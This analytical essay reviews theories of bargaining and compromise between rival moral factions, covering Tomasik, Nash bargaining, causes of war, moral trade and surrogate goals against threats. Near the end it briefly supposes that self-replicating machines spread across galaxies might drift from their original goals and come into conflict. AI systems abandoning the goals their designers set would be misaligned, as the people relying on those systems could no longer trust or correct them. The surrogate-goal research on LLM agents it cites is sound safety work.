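Rules about making offers can sometimes lead two parties to a particular compromise without an arbitrator to choose it. The economists Echenique and Núñez (2026) describe one such procedure in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*. Suppose the ecologists want to leave all wild land alone and the welfarists want to leave none. The ecologists offer a range of percentages of land to leave alone. The welfarists either pick one or reply with a range at least as wide, from which the ecologists must pick. If the ecologists offered only 90% to 100%, the welfarists could reply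 with 0% to 10%, and the ecologists would get at most 10%. They do better to offer 50% to 100%, from which the welfarists will pick 50%. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly general conditions, strategic players end up at a compromise that makes the worse-off party as well off as possible. They measure how well off a party is under an outcome by the proportion of all possible outcomes that the party likes no better. Someone still has to enforce the rules, but doesn't need to know what either side wants. The procedure works only for two parties and treats them as equals, so ecologists with an 80% chance of winning would probably prefer to fight. Echenique and Núñez leave the option of walking away to future work.

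### Three or more factions

Dividing the gains is simpler when utility is transferable, meaning that one party can give some to another without any being lost in the transfer. For this case Tomasik suggests the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when it joins the agreement, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose fighting is worth 20 to the welfarists and 80 to the ecologists, and a deal is worth 120 in total. The welfarists add 20 if they join first and 40 if they join second, so their Shapley value is 30. The ecologists add 80 or 100, so theirs is 90. Each side gets what it expected from fighting plus half of the extra 20 points.

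With three or more factions, some may leave a deal even though it is better for everyone than fighting alone. Suppose three equally strong factions can make a deal worth 120 in total. Each expects 33 from fighting alone, and the Shapley value gives each 40. But suppose any two of them could form an alliance with a three-in-four chance of winning 120 between them. The alliance would be worth 90, or 45 each, so two of them would want to break away. No other split would prevent this, because every pair would need at least 90 to stay, which would require a total of 135.

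Tomasik mentions that this problem does not arise in "convex" games, where a party adds at least as much by joining a larger group as by joining a smaller one. In the example, the second faction to join adds 57 points but the third adds only 30, so the game is not convex. Tomasik doubts that real contests will always be convex.

If utility is not transferable, game theory offers several ways to divide the gains. Tomasik cites the game theorist Sergiu Hart, who compared proposals from 1963, 1969 and 1992 that can divide the same gains differently. Tomasik suggests that one of them might eventually stand out as the natural choice. His argument for compromise needs a solution for this case, since he imagines billions of egoists and several larger factions bargaining over the future.

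### Why adding up values is not enough

Tomasik also considers a simpler method that would work for any number of factions. His lists of weights on happiness, knowledge, paperclips and so on are vectors, which we can picture as arrows in a space with one dimension for each value. Adrian Hutter suggested that the length of an arrow could represent how many people hold those values. Tomasik adds that it could represent their power, and asks whether the sum of all the arrows would then be a natural compromise. For the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser with half its power, the sum is

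$$2(1,0)+(0,1)=(2,1),$$

the same two-to-one split as in the power-weighted compromise.

The method stops working when someone invents a staple with room for a paperclip inside. The invention doesn't change either side's values or power, so the sum is still $(2,1)$. But the staple maximiser can now bargain for more than a third of the metal by offering to put paperclips inside its staples.

Suppose, for example, that there are 300 units of metal. Each unit can make one paperclip, one staple, or one staple containing a small paperclip that counts as half of an ordinary one. If the two sides fight, the paperclip maximiser expects 200 paperclips. The staple maximiser expects 100 staples, and wouldn't put paperclips inside them if it won. Under the Nash solution, each gets half of the metal. The staple maximiser makes 150 staples. The paperclip maximiser makes 150 paperclips and gets the equivalent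 of another 75 inside the staples, for a total of 225. It gets less metal than its power alone would give it, but more paperclips. Tomasik points out this possibility in the PDF edition.

### Arms races and threats

The staple maximiser gains leverage from being able to do its rival a favour. A faction can also gain leverage from being able to do harm, and the Nash solution does not distinguish between the two. This is probably the most serious objection to a bargain based on power, because such a bargain rewards factions for building up power and making threats.

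Suppose the welfarists in the 80–20 case raise their chance of winning from 20% to 30% before they bargain. Their score in the Nash solution rises from 33.3 to 43.2, and the ecologists' falls from 88.9 to 81.4. The welfarists gain almost one point for each percentage point of winning chance, so both sides have a reason to keep building power until they sign an agreement. If their efforts cancel out, the odds stay the same and both have wasted resources. A movement that follows Tomasik's advice and holds out for better terms prolongs this competition.

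Threats can move the terms much further. In Nash's own theory, as *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes it, each player first chooses a threat, and what the players can expect without an agreement depends on those threats.

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) applies the Nash solution to countries that cut off trade to force concessions. If the crisis puts political pressure $L_i$ on the target's government and $L_j$ on the coercer's, the target makes a concession worth

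$$x=\frac{1}{2}(L_i-L_j).$$

If the pressure is 10 on the target and 4 on the coercer, the concession is 3. If the coercer could add 4 to the pressure on the target while adding 2 to its own, the concession would rise to 4. The coercer can therefore gain by making a breakdown worse for both sides, as long as it worsens more for the target. The model also includes a social norm against giving in, which lets a country endure some shortages before its government comes under pressure, and so reduces what the coercer can extract.

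We can extend Tomasik's scale below zero to see what a threat would do to the welfarists. Suppose a ruthless rival with an 80% chance of winning threatens that, if it has to fight and wins, it will create so much suffering that they would score the outcome at −100. Fighting would then be worth

$$0.2\times100+0.8\times(-100)=-60$$

to the welfarists, instead of 20. If they believe the threat, and carrying it out would cost the rival nothing, the Nash solution gives them only 12.7 points and the rival 98.4. They would do better to accept this than to fight, though it is less than the 20 points they could have expected from fighting a rival who made no threats.

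The welfarists could announce that they will never give in, but a rival that doesn't believe them may still make the threat and carry it out, which is the outcome a suffering reducer most wants to avoid. The institute's researchers later looked for a way to make such failures less harmful. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, posted on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog in February 2018, Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent an extra goal for threats to target. The center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* dates his first post on the subject to 2017, presumably because he had already published it on his own website, and credits Oesterheld with proposing the idea in unpublished work in 2016.

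In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. If the change works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Ideally, Alice is as likely to pay as before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a useless sphere and she stays alive.

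The details are difficult to get right. Alice has to choose something that hardly ever occurs naturally, or she would waste effort on preventing it in ordinary life. Threatening the sphere should also be about as attractive to Bob as threatening her life. If it were more attractive, she would invite extortion, and if it were less so, Bob might punish her for making the change by targeting what she originally cared about. Bob also has to believe that she has changed. Once she has, she has a reason to hide it, so Baumann suggests that it is easier to announce the change beforehand. His later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. He thought the idea was more realistic for advanced AI systems than for humans, who can't easily rewrite their own goals.

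If the welfarists had a surrogate goal that worked as intended, the Nash solution would still give them only 12.7 points. Baumann says that Alice may still lose resources to extortion and that this needs a separate solution. But if negotiations failed, the rival would make platinum spheres instead of causing suffering, and a suffering reducer might well care more about that than about a larger share.

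Researchers now treat surrogate goals as one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off whatever strategies they started with. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to get AI agents to treat a threat to burn money like a threat to harm the person they represented. They found that extra training or a step-by-step procedure worked much better than a simple instruction.

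## Why bargains fail and what might make them hold

In *Gains from Trade*, Tomasik asks why compromise isn't more common if it so often beats fighting. Two evenly matched bull seals will fight over a harem of 100 cows when they could take 50 each and avoid injuring each other. Countries go to war instead of estimating who would win and dividing the territory accordingly. Charities on opposite sides of the abortion debate keep spending money on campaigns that cancel each other out, though they could agree to stop.

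He offers three guesses about why we see animals fight instead of bargaining, and says he doesn't know whether any of them is right. Animals may not have evolved the ability to make such deals, perhaps because judging the odds of winning is harder than fighting. The two seals may disagree about who would win, and each has a reason to mislead the other. Or such deals may be common, since many animals settle disputes by displaying their size, and we notice only the failures.

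In a footnote, he works out whether a habit of splitting prizes could last. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2, and the loser of a fight gets −4, so two fighters average −1 each. He adds a type that splits the prize with its own kind, for 1 each, and fights everyone else. Once this type has taken over, a newcomer that always fights would average −1 and one that always backs down would get 0, so neither could spread. But the animals have to recognise their own kind, because one that passed for a splitter and then grabbed everything could get 2.

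### The bargaining range

Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in wars. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how scholars came to see war as a failure of bargaining instead of a pursuit of victory. Fearon (1995) gave an influential statement of this view in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asking why rational leaders would fight when they could agree on the war's likely result beforehand and avoid the losses.

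In his example, two states are dividing 100 dollars. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole 100. War is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, and any split between 31–69 and 69–31 is better for both. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability $p$, and the war would cost the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as fractions of the prize. If both are risk-neutral, they both prefer peace whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

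$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B.$$

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is $c_A+c_B$, so in his example all the gain comes from avoiding the costs of war. Tomasik's wildlife example leaves those costs out, and its gains come from the two sides caring about different animals. A real dispute may offer both kinds of gain, which makes failure to reach a deal harder to explain.

Fearon accepts three explanations for why rational leaders might fight: they have private information and reasons to lie about it, they can't commit to a deal, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. He finds the third less convincing than the other two.

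### Bluffing

If both states are sure they would win, each values war at 80 dollars, and no split of the 100 dollars can satisfy both. Less extreme overconfidence can also prevent a deal, because with these costs they can reach one only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140%. Two states that each expected to win with 65% probability would still settle, since each would accept 45 dollars. At 75%, each would demand 55 dollars, and they would fight.

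Leaders who disagree could share what they know, but Fearon argues that they have a reason not to do so honestly, because a state that seems stronger or more willing to fight gets a better deal.

Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, a survey that Tomasik cites, show how this can ruin an agreement. Country A is either strong, with a 75% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 25% chance. Country B can't tell which and thinks the two equally likely. Suppose the prize is 100 points and war costs each side 5, a figure chosen here to illustrate what they call a "relatively small" cost. A strong A won't accept less than 70. B can secure peace by offering 70, which a weak A would also accept, but B then keeps only 30, less than the 45 it would get on average from war. B does better still by offering slightly more than 20, which gives it about 50 on average, but a strong A refuses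 that offer, so war follows half the time.

A strong country can solve the problem by proving its strength, which is one reason for military parades and public nuclear tests. Once strong countries do this, everyone assumes that a country that shows nothing is weak. Tomasik's guess about animals showing off their size fits this well. But a young moral movement that holds out for better terms because it expects to grow has little to show, since the growth hasn't happened yet.

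### Broken promises

If the animal welfarists win the race to AGI after promising to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, nothing obvious stops them from removing the other 40%. The ecologists can foresee this, so they may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides. Tomasik concedes that his trades depend on robust ways to maintain a compromise, and that these are much harder to find if one faction controls the light cone and faces no opposition.

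Jackson and Morelli say commitment problems are probably the most pervasive reason bargaining fails. Their example of the simplest kind is the Munich Agreement of 1938. Hitler received territory in return for peace and then invaded Czechoslovakia anyway.

A first-strike advantage can destroy even an equal settlement. Suppose two evenly matched countries have 50 points each and war costs each of them 5. Fighting would leave each country with an expected 45 points, less than the 50 it already has, so they stay at peace. If a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning to 70%, attacking is worth 65. Each side now wants to attack, and knowing that the other does too gives it another reason to attack first.

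A side that expects to grow weaker may also fight early. Fearon adds that a shift in power can't explain such a war by itself. The rising side could offer concessions now and in the future, but it can't guarantee the future ones. The same problem applies to Tomasik's prediction that concern for animals would rise dramatically. If the welfarists' rivals believed him, they would have a reason to entrench their position while they still could, unless the welfarists found a way to bind their more powerful successors.

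Jackson and Morelli describe several ways to make a promise hold without an outside enforcer. The parties can arrange the settlement so that neither would gain from a later war. They can make payments gradually, so that the receiver always has more to lose by attacking than by waiting. A country may also keep a promise so that other countries will believe the promises it makes to them. None of these would restrain a faction that had already won everything and no longer needed anyone's trust.

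The cause of a conflict also affects how long it lasts. When two sides fight because they disagree about which is stronger, the fighting reveals the answer and they can then settle. A commitment problem can keep a war going until one side wins or the losses become unbearable.

### Stakes that nobody will divide

Fearon gives abortion and the succession to a throne as examples of issues that may be impossible to divide, though he finds neither entirely convincing. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince should become king of Spain. In principle, the candidates could have alternated, or one side could have paid the other to withdraw. Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars between families. So when leaders treat something as indivisible, Fearon thinks the real obstacle is usually something else, often domestic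 politics.

Powell (2006) challenged Fearon's view that indivisible stakes can leave no room for a deal. As Jackson and Morelli explain Powell's argument, the two sides could always hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, which is a commitment problem.

Sacred values are another obstacle to compromise. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise. This happens with holy places and abortion, and even with a modern issue such as Iran's nuclear programme. He refers readers to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on such trade-offs. Cash payments, which Fearon suggests for disputes over things that can't be divided, could therefore make agreement harder.

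People seem readier to give up one sacred value for another than for money, so Tomasik concludes that compromise over sacred values needs more than one kind of thing to trade. In the wildlife case, an ecologist who would be insulted by payment for a forest might agree to lose some insects if the welfarists promised to protect that forest permanently. The scores of 60 out of 100 can't represent this because they measure how good the final arrangement is, and people with sacred values also care about what kind of offer they are accepting.

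Jackson and Morelli think some religious leaders cannot be bargained with, because these leaders see themselves as channels for a higher being rather than as people making choices. The two think such leaders are rarer than they seem. The Thirty Years' War was partly about religion, but its factions also wanted territory and autonomy, and they eventually reached a settlement that held.

### Two further causes

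Jackson and Morelli's survey keeps Fearon's three causes and adds two. One is that the people who negotiate may have different interests from the people they represent. A leader may gain glory from a war in which citizens die. Citizens may even accept a greater risk of war by choosing a leader more hawkish than themselves, because such a leader gets better terms. A similar conflict of interest could arise in a campaigning charity, whose staff might lose their jobs if it made peace with its opponents.

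Bargaining can also fail because there are too many parties. Among three countries, as among three factions, any two can gang up on the third. Even a dispute that seems to have only two sides can have too many parties. Jackson and Morelli describe Israelis and Palestinians as two collections of factions, which makes it hard for either side to make a credible promise on behalf of all its members. Deep ecologists might have the same trouble, since some would accept robot animals and others wouldn't.

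| Cause of failure | How it could affect the cases in Tomasik's essay |
|---|---|
| Private information | Each seal exaggerates its strength |
| No way to commit | The winner of the AGI race breaks its promise |
| Indivisible stakes | Ecologists hold wild places sacred and refuse payment |
| Negotiators with their own interests | Charity staff depend on the campaign continuing |
| Many parties | Some ecologists reject a deal that others have signed |

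### Cancelling donations

Opposed charities seem to offer the easiest compromise, since they need only stop working against each other. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2008, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, that charities for and against gun control should agree to "cancel" some of their funds and give the money to a cause both sides support. The balance between them would stay the same, and the shared cause would gain.

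Tomasik wondered why nobody had made this kind of bargain work. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or one side may be less effective and not want to admit it by accepting a worse exchange rate. The charities may also do work that doesn't cancel out, such as the medical services Planned Parenthood provides in addition to lobbying. And some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on.

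Ord (2015) developed the idea in *Moral Trade*, two years after Tomasik first published his essay. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Either can end the deal at any time, and they check in with each other once a year. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but by making a small sacrifice he gets several hundred dollars more a year to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

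In his version of the donation swap, Rebecca opposes gun control and Christopher supports it. Each planned to give $1,000 to a campaign, but they agree to send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The swap can work even if both are overconfident. Suppose each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. Rebecca then sees the two campaign donations together as equivalent to a $500 donation to her side, so she should prefer the swap if she values a dollar to Oxfam more than a quarter as much as a dollar to her campaign. Even if she thought Christopher's donation would achieve nothing, she should agree if she valued a dollar to Oxfam more than half as much. So overconfidence alone probably doesn't explain why such swaps are rare.

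Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, which he divides into two kinds. One is factual trust, which is trust that the other person is keeping the deal. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, but she can ask him, and he can ask to see her donation receipts. Strangers could each put money into escrow, an account held by a third party, and lose it if they cheated.

Counterfactual trust is about what the other person would have done anyway. If Paul had been about to give up meat, Victoria would gain nothing from the deal, and even Paul may not know whether he would have. If there was a 30% chance that he would have done so without the deal, she should value it 30% less. Contracts can't solve this, and a longer deal makes it worse, because it is harder to guess what someone would have been doing in ten years. Ord therefore recommends fairly short agreements between friends or people whose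 honesty is well known.

In a footnote he raises a serious problem for utilitarians, including negative ones. If nobody can enforce a deal and cheating wouldn't harm anyone's reputation, then under most theories that judge acts only by their consequences, a person should break the deal whenever that would do more good. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong is a safer partner. A suffering reducer who wants to trade may need a firm reputation for keeping promises even when keeping them works against their goals.

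Moral trade could also encourage bad behaviour, as when someone starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord expects this to limit the benefits without making trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers they thought did more harm than good.

People have tried some moral trades. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, and in return a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. Before the 2012 election, the law professor Eric Zolt set up Repledge, a site that would match donations to Republicans and Democrats and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any trades. Ord says the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the legal questions and presumes that Repledge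 closed for this reason. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, says the commission eventually approved the site and blames a lack of funds, citing the founder's estimate that it would have cost 2 million dollars to run.

### Would people agree to it?

In an early draft, Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, reports two survey experiments, with nearly 4,400 people in total, on how Americans would respond to donation swaps. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having 100 dollars for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who wanted to give the same amount to the opposite cause. A friend suggested that both give their money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. Among the half of participants who considered donations to political parties, 86.2% agreed to the deal, compared with 73% of the half who considered donations for or against abortion rights.

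Pelc also asked everyone, including those who had agreed, for the main reason they might hesitate.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side uses money better | 12% | 14% |
| People shouldn't make deals about political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

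Distrust was the most common worry on both issues, as Ord would have expected. But objections of principle were much more common on abortion, where people chose the two such objections, taken together, more often than distrust. Few people chose Tomasik's explanation, overconfidence in one's own side.

Before asking the question, Pelc told some participants that members of Congress often trade votes. Pelc expected this to make the deal seem normal, but it made them less willing to agree. The effect was stronger among people who judged acts by rules and duties, and disappeared among those who judged mainly by results. Pelc suggests that the comparison may have reminded people of their distaste for bargaining over principles, which fits Tomasik's remarks on sacred values. The result also suggests that praising a compromise as a clever deal may not be the best way to win support for it.

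The second study took place in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign and included only Democrats and Republicans, 2,139 in all. This time the shared cause was public parks, which Pelc chose because few people feel strongly about them. About 83% still agreed. Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78% against 88%), but the strength of the other person's partisanship made almost no difference.

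These figures say little about whether people would keep such a deal. Nobody gave up any money, and participants agreed only on condition that the other person did the same. Pelc's own model shows why that matters. A partisan's payoff is

$$\gamma\,(D_{own}-D_{rival})+\alpha\,(200-D_{own}-D_{rival}),$$

where the two $D$s are the donations to each party, $\gamma$ is how much the partisan cares about the party contest and $\alpha$ is how much she values a dollar for parks. If $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.6$, both sides get 0 when they fund their parties and 120 when they both fund parks. But someone who cheats while the other keeps the deal gets 160, and the victim gets −40. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising $\gamma$ to 3 leaves the value of an honest swap at 120 but raises the reward for cheating to 360, so deals between the most committed opponents would need the most enforcement.

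### Agreements across galaxies

Distance would make all these problems worse. Jackson and Morelli mention that medieval crusaders could be weeks or months from the rulers who had sent them, which could prevent an agreement both sides would have liked. Tomasik considers a civilisation spread across the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years wide. Each galaxy might send digital copies of its representatives to a congress at the centre. The most distant copies would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to get back.

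One round of talks would therefore last 110 million years. If the supercluster stayed together for a trillion years, there would be time for about 10,000 rounds. This estimate ignores the expansion of space, which would probably reduce the number.

Tomasik also doubts that a radio signal could travel so far without relay stations. He uses an estimate that a 22-terawatt signal is detectable at 720 light-years, and notes that multiplying the power by 100 multiplies the range by ten. His figures give more reason for hope than he suggests. By the same rule, a signal detectable at 55 million light-years would need about 130 billion terawatts, only about one three-thousandth of the Sun's output. An advanced civilisation might manage that, but the signal would still take 55 million years to arrive.

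Verification is harder still, because the inhabitants of a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors and report that all was well, and it would be millions of years before anyone else could respond. Tomasik's best suggestion is to have a similar mix of factions in every galaxy, so that ecologists and welfarists could keep each other in check. This is a self-enforcing agreement of the kind Jackson and Morelli describe, but it would fail wherever one faction eliminated the others.

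Tomasik advises the factions to agree on how to share the future before anyone sends out the first self-replicating probes. They could each take a different region, or they could settle on a single compromise design and send it everywhere. He prefers the shared design because it removes the temptation to grab more than a fair share. Either agreement would last only if the machines kept their original goals for billions of years while they learned and changed. Tomasik thinks this would be very difficult, and that machines in galaxies out of contact with each other might develop different values and eventually come into conflict.

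A compromise within the Milky Way would be easier, since the galaxy is only 100,000 light-years wide. Tomasik says losing the rest of the supercluster would reduce the number of stars by a factor of about 1,000 and "shouldn't affect our expected-value calculations too much". That seems wrong for anyone who values stars in proportion to their number, as a classical utilitarian would, because a bargain limited to the Milky Way would settle only about a thousandth of what was at stake for them.

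### Changing what people want

Tomasik suggests remedies in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*. The most original is moral blending, which encourages each side to adopt some of the other's values. If ecologists and welfarists both came to care equally about ecosystems and animal suffering, they would choose something like the compromise without having to negotiate.

Tomasik sees blending values as a form of commitment. Anger commits people to retaliate even when doing so hurts them, and love commits them to care for a partner. Likewise, people who have come to share a rival's concerns have no reason to cheat once they gain power. Blending can also work now, without courts that will last into the far future. Tomasik suggests that religious tolerance became a moral value in Europe partly because wars of religion had done so much harm.

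Tomasik claims that both sides should welcome a blending of their values roughly in proportion to their power. This isn't true on his own illustrative curve from *Gains from Trade*. People who weighted the two sides' scores equally would choose the point with the highest total, where the welfarists get 50 and the ecologists 75. Judged by their original values, the welfarists would have gained nothing over an even fight. In the 80–20 contest, people with blended values would choose 12.5 for the welfarists and 98.4 for the ecologists, which leaves the welfarists with less than the 20 they could expect from fighting. The exact figures depend on the curve, but in general, maximising a weighted total doesn't guarantee either side what it could have expected without an agreement. A small movement such as Tomasik's has the most to lose from this.

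Tomasik notes that some religions and cults already act on this worry by discouraging close friendships with outsiders, because these would predictably draw members away. He hopes that liberal education, interfaith conversations, and films and books about other lives will blend most people's values. He doesn't expect these to be especially cost-effective for donors, since many others already support them, but he thinks they are fairly safe bets.

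### Changing the conditions

Transparency addresses both bluffing and broken promises. Tomasik imagines public "karma" scores that fall when someone cheats, so that how someone behaves in a single deal has lasting consequences. Openness between governments helps verify arms-control treaties. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on the physicist Leó Szilárd's idea that a country might want to protect foreign spies, because only they can convince an enemy that the country isn't planning a surprise attack. Tomasik recognises that surveillance can also support tyranny, and suggests letting citizens watch the authorities in return.

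Democracy gives rivals a peaceful way to compete and some assurance that they will be able to compete again. The record between countries is encouraging. Lake and Wan write that democracies "did not lack motives for war" but did not fight one another. One explanation in Jackson and Morelli's survey is that democratic leaders need the support of more people, so losing a war hurts them more. This helps restrain leaders who gain from wars that harm their citizens. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, since voters can still choose a hawk to drive a harder bargain.

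Tomasik also expects trade to reduce wars, because countries that depend on each other have more to lose. He takes seriously the historian Margaret MacMillan's counterargument that globalisation may have intensified local and nationalist feeling before the First World War, and in any case didn't prevent the war. He guesses that any such effect is temporary, but gives no evidence.

Tomasik does cite numbers for personal contact. According to the contact hypothesis, people become more tolerant of another group when they meet its members as equals and work with them towards a common goal. Relying on Wikipedia, he reports an analysis of 515 studies that found a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between contact and the absence of conflict. He calls this extensive support, but also mentions the political scientist Robert Putnam's finding that people in more diverse communities sometimes trust each other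 less. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 means that contact accounts for only about 4% to 9% of the variation in conflict. It also doesn't show that contact reduces conflict, since tolerant people may seek out more contact.

Pelc's second study included a small test of a related idea. Participants answered questions about the opposing party either before hearing about the donation swap or after learning that their counterpart had agreed to it. Those who answered afterwards were slightly warmer towards that party, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An imaginary deal with a stranger is a very weak form of contact, so this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Stronger forms of contact can be hard to arrange. Tomasik describes a 1990s programme that brought together young scholars and policymakers from India and Pakistan. It shut down because both governments opposed it and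 participants had trouble getting visas.

His most ambitious remedy is a world government that could enforce agreements between countries, as a state enforces contracts between citizens. Until then, he recommends clear rules, monitoring, known penalties, and institutions that assure countries they will keep dealing with each other, since repeated dealings make cooperation easier. Jackson and Morelli caution that the members of any outside enforcer need their own reasons to enforce the agreement. Control of a world government would also be valuable in itself, so rival factions would first have to agree on who held it.

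### Does it help to teach game theory?

Tomasik's case relies heavily on game theory, so he asks whether spreading game theory does any good. In the standard theory, the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played only once is to defect, but some people would cooperate by instinct. He cites the psychologist Joshua Greene's observation that people tend to cooperate in a version of the game with many players, and stop when they start to calculate. Teaching people the theory might make them more selfish.

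But game theory can also show people that a lawsuit or a war is wasteful, and help them design rules or side payments that make cooperation worthwhile. The game theorist Roger Myerson hoped that this kind of social science would help humanity handle its physical inventions. Tomasik points out that a game theorist would be likely to think so, but he still agrees with Myerson. This is partly because he expects rational agents to learn the theory eventually whatever anyone does, since those who don't will tend to lose resources. In that case, it would be better to emphasise the theory's hopeful side early.

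If Fearon is right, teaching game theory can prevent only some fights. The leaders in his models already understand it perfectly, and they still go to war when they can't trust each other's claims or promises. Teaching it can prevent fights that start from a mistake, such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Preventing the others requires something that changes the parties' situation, such as an inspector, a deposit in escrow or a court.

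## Persuasion, factual disagreement and shared research

In *Gains from Trade*, Tomasik separates factual disagreements, such as disputes over which of two factions would win a fight, from disagreements about values, and he expects the factual ones to be the smaller problem in the long run. Facts are the same for everyone, so one person's belief is evidence for others. If a careful friend thinks the last train leaves at eleven, we have some reason to think so too. Tomasik describes values as things people want, which differ from person to person, so a friend's love of opera is no evidence that we ought to love it.

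This distinction between factual and moral disagreement assumes that there are no moral facts to discover. If there were, a thoughtful person's moral judgement would be evidence, just as her memory of the timetable is, and moral disagreement might shrink too.

### From common priors to agreement

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before looking at the evidence. Tomasik points out that our priors come from our genes and surroundings, so we would have had someone else's priors if we had grown up in their place. If one person's brain is badly damaged, both people should trust the healthy brain's priors more, because evolution shaped normal brains to track the truth. If there is no reason to trust one brain over the other, he thinks both people should recognise that they are in the same position and merge their priors into one, though not necessarily by averaging. He takes this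 idea from the economist Robin Hanson.

He then relies on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior, and each updates it correctly on what they have learned. If their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal, even if the two people haven't shown each other their evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

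Suppose an urn contains either two red balls for every blue one or two blue for every red, and Carla and David both start out thinking it 50% likely that the urn is mostly red. Carla draws a ball in private, sees that it is red and puts it back. She now thinks it two-thirds likely that the urn is mostly red. David then privately draws a blue ball and thinks it one-third likely. Once they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other drew, and both return to 50%. But if Carla had started at 80% and David at 50%, sharing everything would have returned them to those figures, because the two draws cancel out.

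Tomasik mentions the need for common priors but not for common knowledge, which is hard to achieve between rivals who have reasons to lie, as both sides do in Fearon's account of war. Even if two states began with identical priors, one learns little when the other announces that it has a 75% chance of winning, because the announcement may be a bluff.

Even honest people lack the time and computing power to converge fully. Tomasik recommends a rough version: become less certain when other smart people disagree, ask them why, and move partway towards their views, especially if they do the same. He also admits that many people reject the theory. Some religious believers hold that scripture or faith alone can justify a belief, and even some Bayesian atheists deny that rational people must converge.

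His optimism is about the distant future. If it is rational to give weight to other people's beliefs, agents who do so should make fewer mistakes, and competition should favour them. In the meantime, many political disputes are at least nominally about facts, such as whether gun control reduces violent crime, though he notes that they tend to become emotional disputes about values. In Forethought's later essay on compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that much apparent moral disagreement is really factual. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think this supports only very limited kinds of moral convergence.

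In a passage on disagreements among effective altruists, Tomasik welcomes having many groups act on different opinions, because a movement learns faster when it tries different things. He adds that society would have fewer new companies if founders weren't overconfident, and might have fewer new theories if people pushed theirs less hard. He probably wrote some of this passage after the first version of the essay, since in the PDF edition it links to a blog post from 21 September 2013.

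Diversity of opinion is more dangerous when one person acting alone can undo everyone else's restraint, a problem that Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous recipe, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. In such cases, Tomasik wants everyone to give weight to the others' judgement before acting.

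### When only one side gives way

Tomasik sometimes states his views more strongly than he believes them, and he explains why with an example about the number of countries in the world. Alice thinks there are about 180 and Bob thinks there are about 210. If both move to the middle they arrive at 195, the number of independent states that the US Department of State recognises. But suppose Alice won't move, and the two of them make decisions by averaging their views. If Bob moves to 195 by himself, his own belief becomes more accurate but the joint estimate becomes

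$$\frac{180+195}{2}=187.5.$$

The table gives the joint estimate for each combination.

| | Bob stays at 210 | Bob moves to 195 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays at 180 | 195 | 187.5 |
| Alice moves to 195 | 202.5 | 195 |

The example may look rigged, because the truth happens to lie exactly halfway between the two guesses. If there were really 185 countries, Bob's concession would have helped. But the argument survives in a more general form. When Bob moves alone, the group counts Alice's guess twice, once in her vote and once in his:

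$$187.5=0.75\times180+0.25\times210.$$

This is a mistake if the two guesses deserve equal weight, whatever the truth is, but Bob would be right to move if Alice's guess deserved three quarters of the weight.

Tomasik calls the situation a sort of epistemic prisoner's dilemma, but he recognises that it lacks the conflict of interest of the ordinary game. If both people want an accurate joint estimate, neither gains by refusing to update while the other does. They only need to make sure they update together, which also saves them from arguing.

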